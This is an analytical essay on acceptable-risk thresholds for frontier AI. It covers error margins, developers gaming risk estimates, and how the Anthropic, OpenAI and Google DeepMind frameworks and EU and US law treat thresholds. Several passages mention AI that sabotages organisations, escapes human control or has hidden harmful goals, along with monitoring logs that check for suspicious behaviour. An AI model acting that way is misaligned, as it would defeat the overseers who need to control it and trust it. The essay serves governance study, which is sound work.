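The clinic estimates that its heart patients each have a 24 in a million chance per year of dying from missed urgent symptoms. If it had set a ceiling of 10 in a million before calculating this, it would now have to add safeguards. If it sets the ceiling afterwards, somebody will point out that 24 in a million is tiny next to a heart patient's other risks and suggest a limit of 30.

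In 2024, Koessler and colleagues set out arguments for and against fixed thresholds for frontier AI, and others have since added to both sides.

### Setting the limit before seeing the results

A limit set in advance makes it harder to excuse a bad result but, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge, a company that can't move the limit can still lower its risk estimate. Fixing the limit is still an improvement, because outsiders can check an estimate against evidence, whereas no test could prove that a limit of 30 in a million is wrong. For example, if the clinic claimed that its clinicians miss only 5% of urgent symptoms, a test with planted errors could disprove the claim.

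The protection also depends on who can change the limit. Setting it early achieves little if the clinic's manager can raise it the day after the results arrive. The risk register should therefore record the date of each limit and the reasons for any change.

A limit can also make people act on an estimate, but a limit with no stated consequence is as easy to ignore as the estimate. Without a limit, the clinic could calculate 24 in a million, file the figure and carry on. It could instead decide beforehand that if the estimate is above 10 in a million, clinicians will write all replies to heart patients themselves until a second check is in place.

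### Comparing harms and choosing safeguards

If limits for different risks use the same unit, such as deaths per year, a company can hold cyber attacks and biological weapons to the same standard. Capability thresholds set without such a unit may allow far more risk in one field than in the other. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could keep standards consistent across fields using risk estimates alone. Suppose two of the clinic's failures are both at twice their limit, and halving the first would cost $10,000 while halving the second would cost $1 million. Both need work, but the clinic would have to use the estimates and costs to decide where to start.

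Limits on risk also deal directly with harm to people outside the company, whereas a limit on capability may restrict a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. But risk limits work only for harm that somebody can count. Deaths and dollars are fairly easy to set limits on, while Ziosi and colleagues note that discrimination and human rights violations are hard to express as clear estimates. A ceiling on deaths would do little for the clinic's non-native speakers, who mostly get confusing advice, so they need a separate criterion.

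Another argument for a limit is that it leaves the choice of safeguards open. A rule that two clinicians must read every draft would stay in force even if software became better at catching wrong doses. Under a limit, the clinic could switch to the software, and suppliers would have a reason to improve it. But a limit is harder for the regulator to check. An inspector can quickly see whether two people read each draft, but needs a lot of data to confirm that a risk is below 10 in a million. Koessler and colleagues think regulators may have to make their own risk estimates.

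### How often an unreliable estimate gives the wrong answer

The strongest objection to a fixed threshold is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of frontier AI reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well why models fail. The information is also split between developers, who know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence about possible attackers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that modellers can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened.

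How much this matters depends on the size of the errors. Suppose 90% of estimates fall between a tenth of the true risk and ten times it. Suppose also that the errors are log-normal, meaning they form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low.

A system whose true risk is three times the limit passes if its estimated risk is less than a third of its true risk. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the standard deviation of the errors is 1 ÷ 1.645, or 0.61. A factor of three is 0.48 on that scale, or 0.78 standard deviations. About 22% of a normal distribution lies more than 0.78 standard deviations below the mean, so the system passes about 22% of the time.

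A safety margin reduces these mistakes. With a tenfold margin, a system passes only if its estimate is below a tenth of the limit:

| True risk of the system | Passes with no margin | Passes with a threefold margin | Passes with a tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the limit | 5% | 0.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 3 times the limit | 22% | 6% | 0.8% |
| A third of the limit | 78% | 50% | 19% |
| A tenth of the limit | 95% | 81% | 50% |

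The tenfold margin rejects almost every system that is three times over the limit, but it also rejects half of those that are ten times safer than they need to be. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin when the harm is severe or irreversible. But rejecting a safe system can also do harm. If the clinic rejects a good assistant, its patients may wait longer for replies, including some with urgent symptoms.

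Jackson and colleagues want numerical thresholds, even when the estimates are uncertain, so that people can tell when a system is approaching one. But a single estimate gives a poor warning, because the errors are so large that two estimates of the same system could easily be half the limit and twice the limit.

A better rule would require the top of the estimate's 90% range to be below the limit. At present this means a tenfold margin, because the top of the range is ten times the estimate, but the margin would shrink as the evidence improved. Averaging five estimates on a logarithmic scale would narrow the range to a factor of about three, if their errors were independent. With the resulting threefold margin, the rule would pass a system at three times the limit less than 0.1% of the time and refuse one at a tenth of the limit about 3% of the time.

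That improvement is hard to get in practice. Five teams that use the same incident reports and leave out the same scenarios will share many errors, which averaging doesn't remove. The rule would also reward developers for overstating how precise their estimates are.

The calculation is also generous in assuming that estimates are too high as often as they are too low. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that many current estimates are closer to lower bounds, while a threshold may call for a cautious upper estimate. If the modelled scenarios account for only a third of the true risk, a system at three times the limit passes half the time with no margin and 5% of the time with a tenfold margin.

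These numbers are a stronger argument against a limit used on its own than against limits in general. A company that releases a model without setting a limit still relies on somebody's guess about the risk, and outsiders cannot check that guess because it isn't written down.

### Harms too large to multiply

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) raise a different problem in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper on safety assurance (showing that a system is safe enough to use). If human extinction counts as infinitely severe, then a model with even a negligible chance of causing it has infinite expected harm and cannot meet any finite limit.

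Feakins and colleagues think that the ALARP principle, with its test of gross disproportion, eases the difficulty, but it does so only if somebody puts a finite value on preventing extinction. If extinction counts as an infinite harm, any reduction in its probability is worth any price, so the operator can never stop reducing the risk.

Regulators can avoid the multiplication by limiting the probability of each size of disaster separately. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear rule that limits the yearly probability of an accident killing 10 people to one in 100,000. The limit is one in 10 million for 100 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000 deaths. It falls faster than the number of deaths rises, which reflects a special aversion to large accidents. A similar rule for AI would produce a usable limit, but somebody would still have to estimate extremely small probabilities.

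### Picking the lowest estimate

A fixed limit also gives developers an incentive to seek low estimates. If a system's true risk is three times the limit, a single estimate with the errors described above will wrongly pass it 22% of the time. A developer could instead commission five estimates and submit the lowest. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five exceed the limit is 0.78 to the fifth power, or about 30%, so the system passes about 70% of the time. With ten estimates, it passes 91% of the time.

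This can happen even when a team is honest. It can try several sets of assumptions, find reasons to distrust the ones that give high numbers, and sincerely believe that the lowest estimate is the best. A tenfold margin cuts the chance of passing with the lowest of five estimates to about 4%. Requiring the developer to register every estimate before it starts and use the median cuts the chance to about 7%, even without a margin.

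Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors, but this helps less if the developer chooses them. A developer that hears preliminary views from five outsiders and hires the most optimistic one gets the same 70% chance. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many early audits described as external, the developer chose and paid the assessor, decided what to examine, and could sometimes block publication of bad results.

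Proposed remedies include paying assessors from a common fund, having a regulator assign them in rotation, and giving them a legal right to publish critical findings. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also suggests random assignment, and warns against letting an organisation audit a developer it has sold other services to. Random assignment would bring the 70% back down to 22% rather than to zero, because a disinterested assessor can still be wrong. Assessors also need access to more than a model's outputs, because those who see only the outputs tend to find fewer of its risks.

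### Splitting an estimate among assessors

Koessler and colleagues also suggest giving each assessor only one part of the estimate. For a biological attack, different people would judge how much AI helps with the idea, the materials, growing the agent, preparing it for use and releasing it. A single assessor who wanted a low total could reduce all five figures by 37%, which would cut their product by about 90%. If only one of five assessors reduced their figure by 37%, the product would fall by 37%.

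But splitting can produce an estimate that is too low even if everyone is honest. Suppose a model is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong model gives an attacker an 80% chance of completing each of five steps, and a weak one gives a 20% chance. Each assessor reports the average, 50%, and multiplying the five estimates gives about 3%. The actual chance is about 16%, because an attacker completes all five steps about 33% of the time with a strong model and almost never with a weak one.

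The coordinator can prevent this error by asking each assessor for two figures, one for a strong model and one for a weak one. The person who combines the answers could still bias the result, so that person should also be an outsider.

### Systems with too many uses to list

Critics of risk thresholds compare general-purpose AI with electricity, whose suppliers can't foresee every use or prevent every harm. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law already deals with this problem. A company usually isn't liable for a harm it contributed to only remotely, and a regulator could likewise specify which harms count towards a limit. It might count attacks that criminals carry out with a model's help but not the unemployment of workers the model replaces.

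In their view, limits on developers are most justified when a single event could do enormous harm and no other company stands between the developer and that harm. A wrong dose in a patient's message doesn't meet these conditions, because the clinic chose to use the model for medical replies and can check them. The clinic should have its own limit for this failure. The comparison with electricity is weak in this case because the clinic's assistant has one purpose.

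Deciding which harms count leaves open how to add them up across companies. If ten developers may each add one in a million to everyone's yearly risk of death, the total can rise by ten in a million while each developer stays within its limit. Koessler and colleagues describe a related problem in which a developer measures the risk it adds against a world that already includes its competitors' expected models, and can then justify a reckless release by predicting that the others will be reckless.

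### Borrowing limits from aviation and nuclear power

One way to set a threshold for AI is to copy an existing limit from another industry. Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD held a discussion about thresholds at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, with people from the nuclear and aviation industries, AI developers such as Google DeepMind and Meta, and the EU's AI Office. According to the OECD's account, some participants thought that limits like aviation's one in a billion per flight-hour would be hard to set for frontier AI, because the technology is new, keeps changing, has little history of incidents and can do so many different things. Others pointed out that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

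That reply answers only part of the objection. People can set limits for a new technology. But nuclear engineers could test pumps and valves separately and combine the results, and a power station's purpose doesn't change after it opens. Aviation had accident records to start from. AI comes closest to these conditions in narrow uses such as the clinic's, where staff can count the failures.

Participants also warned against applying one standard to every kind of AI risk. Cybercrime is well established, while risks from models acting autonomously are newer. A limit on added cybercrime damage could at least be compared with reported losses, but there is no similar record for a limit on the chance that a model escapes human control.

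Copying a limit also means copying somebody else's judgement about which risks are worth taking. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year, apparently because they copied one another. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for that limit than it seems. Regulators have copied less when setting limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people, and there a British limit for transporting dangerous substances is 100,000 times as high as a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels.

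### The acceptable level as a moral choice

Differences that large are hard to explain by engineering alone. To set a limit, people have to decide how much a life is worth, how much future generations matter, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Critics doubt that a society could agree on the answers for AI.

Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make the choice whenever they release a model. Likewise, if the clinic keeps using the assistant, it accepts a risk of 24 in a million for its heart patients, whether or not anyone writes that down. Recording the accepted risk lets the patients see it and object to it.

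A probabilistic limit may also look objective when it contains many value judgements, as participants at the Paris summit warned. People could mistake the clinic's "10 in a million" for a medical finding. The clinic should therefore record why it chose that figure, including who benefits from faster replies and who bears the risk.

A limit can take fairness into account as well as total harm. For example, oil and gas facilities in the United States must meet stricter limits for vulnerable people in schools, hospitals and prisons. The clinic could set a lower limit for patients who can't easily call for help.

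### What experts said in a survey

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts about many of these arguments in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. The respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). All questions were optional, and between 112 and 161 people answered each one. The average ratings include these:

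| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| If a system exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before release | 1.49 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| The lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.23 |
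| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Limits from other industries may not apply to advanced AI | 0.82 |
| Risk thresholds should take account of limits in other industries | 0.61 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Risk thresholds should not be the basis of a strict rule | 0.00 |

The experts took the objections about reliability and incentives seriously but still wanted risk thresholds to play a part in decisions. They leaned neither way on a strict rule, such as one that bars the release of any system over the limit. They mildly supported borrowing limits from other industries, though they agreed that these might not fit.

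No method of choosing the level got strong support. Using expert opinion averaged 0.63 and using cost-benefit analysis averaged 0.59. Inferring acceptable risk from the risks people tolerate in everyday life, such as driving, averaged −0.02.

The survey is weak evidence that thresholds are a good idea, because respondents were not asked whether they are. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 paper with Koessler, and several of the survey's statements closely follow that paper's proposals. Of the respondents who gave their country, 61% lived in the United States, Britain or France, and the answers are now two years old.

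There was more doubt about thresholds in a public consultation with open questions, which had 45 participants. One participant objected to limits based on probability because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

### Letting thresholds inform decisions

Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A company would consider the risk estimate alongside other evidence, such as tests of the model's capabilities. If the estimate exceeded the threshold, the company might have to run further tests with outsiders, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release.

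They also want companies to use risk thresholds when setting capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. It would then test each new model's capabilities, which it can measure more reliably than risk.

Basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds lets experts make one careful estimate before anybody knows which product it will delay. But that estimate is still uncertain. If it is three times too low, the capability threshold will be too lenient for every model the company tests against it. Separate estimates for each model might not all be wrong in the same direction. Industry may also resist this approach. In the survey, respondents outside the private sector agreed that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds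 (0.70), while those in the private sector were neutral (−0.08).

The middle position gives up much of a fixed threshold's protection against excuses. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that appears to allow too much risk, if the capability is very beneficial or the company has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. A company with a product to sell will often believe both. Koessler and colleagues also expect companies to consider whether a competitor is about to release a similar model, which is a common excuse for going ahead.

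A company can keep some of that protection by making the next step automatic even when the final decision isn't. Suppose an estimate below a tenth of the limit allows a release, an estimate above the limit blocks it, and anything in between triggers a second, independent estimate that must also be below the limit. With the errors assumed earlier, a system whose true risk is three times the limit passes about 5% of the time, and one whose true risk is a tenth of the limit passes about 93% of the time. Requiring a single estimate below a third of the limit lets through about as many of the dangerous systems (6%) but fewer of the safe ones (81%). The two-step rule requires a second estimate whenever the first falls in the middle band, and the developer must not be able to choose who makes it.

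### Who should set the level

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more right and better incentives than companies to set the limit, because much of the harm would fall on people who have no say in the companies' decisions. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, the FAA sets the limit, not the manufacturers.

The survey's respondents strongly opposed leaving thresholds to AI companies alone (−1.43), even as a temporary arrangement until governments take over (−1.03). They mildly opposed leaving thresholds to governments alone (−0.42) and preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). They gave less support to input from the general public (0.66), and some thought the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much.

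The clinic's patients don't need expertise to decide whether a risk of 10 in a million is worth accepting to get a reply the same day, as long as somebody explains what the number means. They are better placed to decide this than the company that sells the assistant. Estimating how often clinicians miss an urgent symptom is a separate task that does take expertise.

Panels have their own weaknesses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that broad participation can make a decision more legitimate but also slower and easier to manipulate. It gives the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose consensus process has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and whose reports have tended to understate the pace of warming. A panel on AI would face similar pressure from developers and rival governments.

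Setting the general limit is also different from accepting a particular risk. Feakins and colleagues explain that in safety engineering, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards or spend more to reduce it. At the clinic, this might be the medical director. A panel of patients and clinicians could set the limit, and an outside assessor could estimate the risk. The director would then take responsibility for the result, but could not raise the limit or replace the assessor.

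## Thresholds in frontier AI frameworks and in law

Developers of frontier AI mostly set their own limits, estimate the risks themselves and decide whether to accept them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

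The Seoul commitments let companies define their thresholds by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, or by other factors such as the safeguards in place. Most chose capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 published policies. Anterola and colleagues report that nine of them have capability thresholds and eight give conditions for halting development.

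### What triggers action at three companies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on December 2. It has four capability thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make such weapons, and the second if it could stand in for the rare experts who can develop new ones. The other two cover AI systems that could sabotage organisations that rely on them, and AI that automates research or dramatically speeds it up.

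For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans next to more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. For example, if a model could help develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its protections to more kinds of use. It recommends that developers also make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally.

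Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company had originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in version 3.0, in February 2026, because the total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

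That could well happen, but the Seoul promise had no exception for it. Anthropic still makes two conditional promises about models that cross its AI research threshold. If it clearly leads the field, it will delay such models until it can make a strong argument that they are safe. If all its competitors have strong safeguards, it will match those safeguards or delay. Neither promise applies when one close competitor has weak safeguards, which is the situation that worries Anthropic.

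Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risk that remains after safeguards and on whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The reports describe likelihood in words. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have undetected severe, pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful goals that affect their behaviour in most situations. It adds that if they do, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

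Such words need anchors as much as FMEA ratings do. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that a model is misaligned in this way and the safeguards would fail is 0.4%. If the words mean 5% and 50%, it is 2.5%, about six times as high.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one with Critical capability could introduce new ones. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

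When OpenAI judges its safeguards, it evaluates how likely severe harm would be once a model is in use with those safeguards in place, but its framework sets no figure for how low that likelihood must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, argues that without a stated level of assurance, the framework isn't much of a commitment. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

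Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, relies on "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds safeguards. Google DeepMind plans those safeguards in advance. In April it also introduced another category, "tracked capability levels", in some fields. Since September 2025, its risk assessments have included an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

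| Company | Current framework | What triggers action | What must follow | How likelihood appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Four capability thresholds, none for cyber attacks | The company's own planned safeguards; regular risk reports | In words such as "very unlikely" |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | High or Critical capability | Safeguards before deployment; for Critical, during development too | In judging safeguards, without a numerical limit |
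| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Critical capability levels | Safeguards and a decision about acceptability | In the acceptability decision, and in the "expected harm" of the cyber level |

### How the cyber thresholds differ

The thresholds for cyber attacks show how much wording matters. Anterola and colleagues compare the companies' texts as of early 2026. Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reached the cyber level if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

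OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do. A model has High capability if it removes bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a larger scale, which it could do by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by finding and exploiting useful software flaws automatically. It has Critical capability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

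One model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Suppose a model automates a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended company. Without it, criminals make 1,000 such attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, or $50 million in total. With it, they make 1,500 attacks and 6% succeed, which raises the total to $90 million. The model has High capability under OpenAI's framework because it automates the attack. But it adds only $40 million of expected harm a year, which hardly counts as severe under Google DeepMind's.

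The reverse can happen too. Suppose another model can't carry out an attack or find a flaw by itself, but gives skilled people excellent advice on disrupting a power grid. If it raises the yearly chance of a $100 billion blackout from 1% to 3%, it adds $2 billion a year in expected harm. That might reach Google DeepMind's level, depending on what the company means by "severe". It would probably not reach OpenAI's High level, because the model automates nothing and doesn't help attackers work on a larger scale.

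An evaluator can test for OpenAI's thresholds more directly, by giving a model simulated networks to attack. For Google DeepMind's, the evaluator also has to estimate how many people would use the model, what they could do without it and how much damage they would cause. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to the harm that matters, but applying it involves all the uncertainty of the cyber harm estimates. Anterola and colleagues think Google DeepMind's level and OpenAI's High level describe roughly similar harm, so the two companies could agree on a common minimum. OpenAI's Critical level has no equivalent at the other companies.

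Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold to compare. In version 2.2, Anthropic noted that models able to automate sophisticated, destructive attacks could pose serious risks, but it hadn't worked out the exact threshold or the safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the category without settling either, and none of the four later revisions brought it back. So no result in the simulated network attack could have put Claude Mythos Preview over a cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy.

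Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities and can hold a model back without a threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. A voluntary pause can protect as well as a required one while it lasts, but outsiders have no published cyber criterion for judging when it should end.

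### OpenAI's response to Astra

OpenAI had to apply its cyber threshold in August 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

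The company also required its strictest security for work involving Astra and monitored every use of the model with tools. It estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It took these steps partly because of Astra and partly because of a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

OpenAI acted before it had established that Astra met the threshold. This works like a safety margin, because a model that might be over the threshold gets the same treatment as one that is. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have trained and tested a possibly dangerous model under weaker security.

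But OpenAI worked out much of the response only after the evidence arrived. It took several weeks to define stronger security requirements, and some Astra work stayed paused while staff moved it to safer systems. The 2025 critique had pointed out that OpenAI hadn't decided how to respond to Critical capability, so the company had to choose under pressure and with a product waiting.

OpenAI concluded from the episode that it needed to go beyond its current framework. Its September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposes that developers write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, before continuing a frontier training run. OpenAI calls such safety cases an aspiration and is still working on a framework for them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before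 release.

### A threshold for the speed of AI research

An AI that speeds up AI research doesn't harm anyone directly, but it could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner. It could also make it harder for people to keep control of AI or to stop a few people from gaining too much power. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a threshold based on a break in the trend of AI progress, rather than on an estimate of expected harm. The steps are to measure AI progress, establish the usual trend, and check whether a new model departs from it.

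Suppose an index that combines many benchmarks normally rises by 10 points a year, and most new models score within two points of the trend line. If the rate of progress doubles, a model released three months later will be only 2.5 points above the old line, which could be chance. The gap will grow to five points after six months and ten after a year. The faster research will therefore have been going on for months before the change in the index is clear.

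Anterola and colleagues think that a threshold of this kind already covers the wording all three companies use. Anthropic's version is the most detailed. It is met if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress becomes twice as fast, so that one year brings two years' usual progress. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain from more computing power and better algorithms, a year at twice the pace would have to bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

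The pace must be twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Because more chips or staff could also break the trend, it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Further acceleration must also seem likely.

Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that its threshold meant doubling the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. It revised the definition again in July. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI's help, and AI brings it back to the old rate. AI has doubled progress compared with what people would have achieved alone, but the threshold is not met because the overall pace hasn't risen. Anthropic reasoned that AI's help might only keep progress at the same pace in this way.

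The next dispute was about Anthropic's models as of July 15, a week after the July revision took effect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

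The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to matter for safety. In Anthropic's example, they correspond to 76-fold and 81-fold gains in a year. A company that takes no extra precautions at 1.97 and many at 2 is relying on a precision that no measure of AI progress has. Anthropic suggests that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements might be sensible.

AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's threshold is similar, but it uses a different baseline and also depends on why progress has sped up.

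Zinner reports that Anthropic told the US securities regulator on November 10 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that it didn't think its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the definition lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

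Acting on expectations avoids the delay in the benchmark example, but it leaves outsiders with less to check. Anthropic hasn't explained which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. These gaps would be more worrying if Anthropic had announced that it was below the threshold, because announcing that it had met the threshold created extra work for the company. However, investors reading the filing may also have seen rapid progress as good news.

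The extra work includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development that other AI systems check for suspicious behaviour, and systematic tests of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic must also get an outside review when a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the report leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. It is unclear whether that requirement applies yet, because the November announcement was about future models.

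### Outside criticism and the developers' reasons

Anterola and colleagues call the companies' thresholds ad hoc and find little justification for them. Many depend on private tests, so outsiders can't check whether a model has crossed a threshold. If one company adopts a weaker threshold, the others face pressure to follow. Ziosi and colleagues find more generally that new safety practices for frontier AI often don't fit established risk management and may undermine it.

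METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines Anthropic's argument from February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. The reviewers thought that the company's report didn't adequately support this conclusion, which is a weaker objection than saying that the risk was high. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the framework's tracked capability levels and higher security standard. However, it finds the new section on governance thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

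The developers have reasons for leaving so much open. Anthropic can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid. OpenAI finds it hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. Google DeepMind argues that its framework will protect society only if other organisations provide similar protection.

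These are good reasons for not promising a precise number, but much weaker ones for letting a developer judge its own safety argument. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate.

### What the law requires

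Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, must reduce the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, to a level "judged to be acceptable". The Act doesn't specify that level, but it requires providers to test their systems against measures and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand.

If the clinic's assistant fell into this category, its maker would have to choose suitable thresholds before testing and be ready to justify them, because it could not look up whether a yearly risk of death of 24 in a million for heart patients was acceptable. The Act therefore makes it somewhat harder for the maker to move the limit after seeing the results, but does little to prevent a lenient choice at the start.

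Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under it, developers estimate each large-scale risk as a score, a grid or a probability distribution, then compare the model with their own acceptance criteria, usually a series of tiers. They may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable with a safety margin.

The tiers must refer to a model's capabilities and may also refer to estimates of risk. A developer can therefore estimate the probability of harm, as the Code requires, and still base its decision mainly on capability. The Code also doesn't specify the size of the safety margin, but the margin must allow for tests that underestimate a model's capabilities, safeguards that work less well than expected, and capabilities that improve after the assessment.

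Anthropic's experience suggests that a fixed margin would be hard to justify. Its first policy required a sixfold buffer in effective computing power between the models it tested and the next threshold. It dropped that figure in 2024 because researchers couldn't confidently predict how large the buffer should be. That uncertainty remains, though, and a generous margin would be safer than a vague one.

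In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to deal with catastrophic risks. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws count a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. California's definition also requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" and the harm to come from a single incident.

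These figures define how large a harm has to be but don't limit its probability. The Dutch nuclear rule sets both size and probability. Suppose one AI model has a 1% chance per year of contributing to an incident that kills 60 people, and another has a 0.01% chance. Both incidents would be large enough for SB 53, but the law sets no probability limit that would make the smaller risk acceptable and the larger one unacceptable.

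A definition of harm can also leave out many deaths. If a model contributed to 12 separate incidents in a year and each killed 40 people, 480 people would die without any incident reaching the law's threshold.

SB 53 lets companies set their own thresholds. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess them. They must then follow that framework, so a company can break the law by ignoring its own threshold, though choosing a lenient one is not in itself a violation. Developers must also publish any significant change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

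The companies also define catastrophe more narrowly in their voluntary frameworks than the law does. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with SB 53's figures in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks, but the Preparedness Framework remains the company's basis for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). A cyber attack that did $2 billion of damage would be large enough to meet California's definition but far below OpenAI's own threshold for severe harm. An auditor therefore has to check which document a company is using when it reports that a risk is low.

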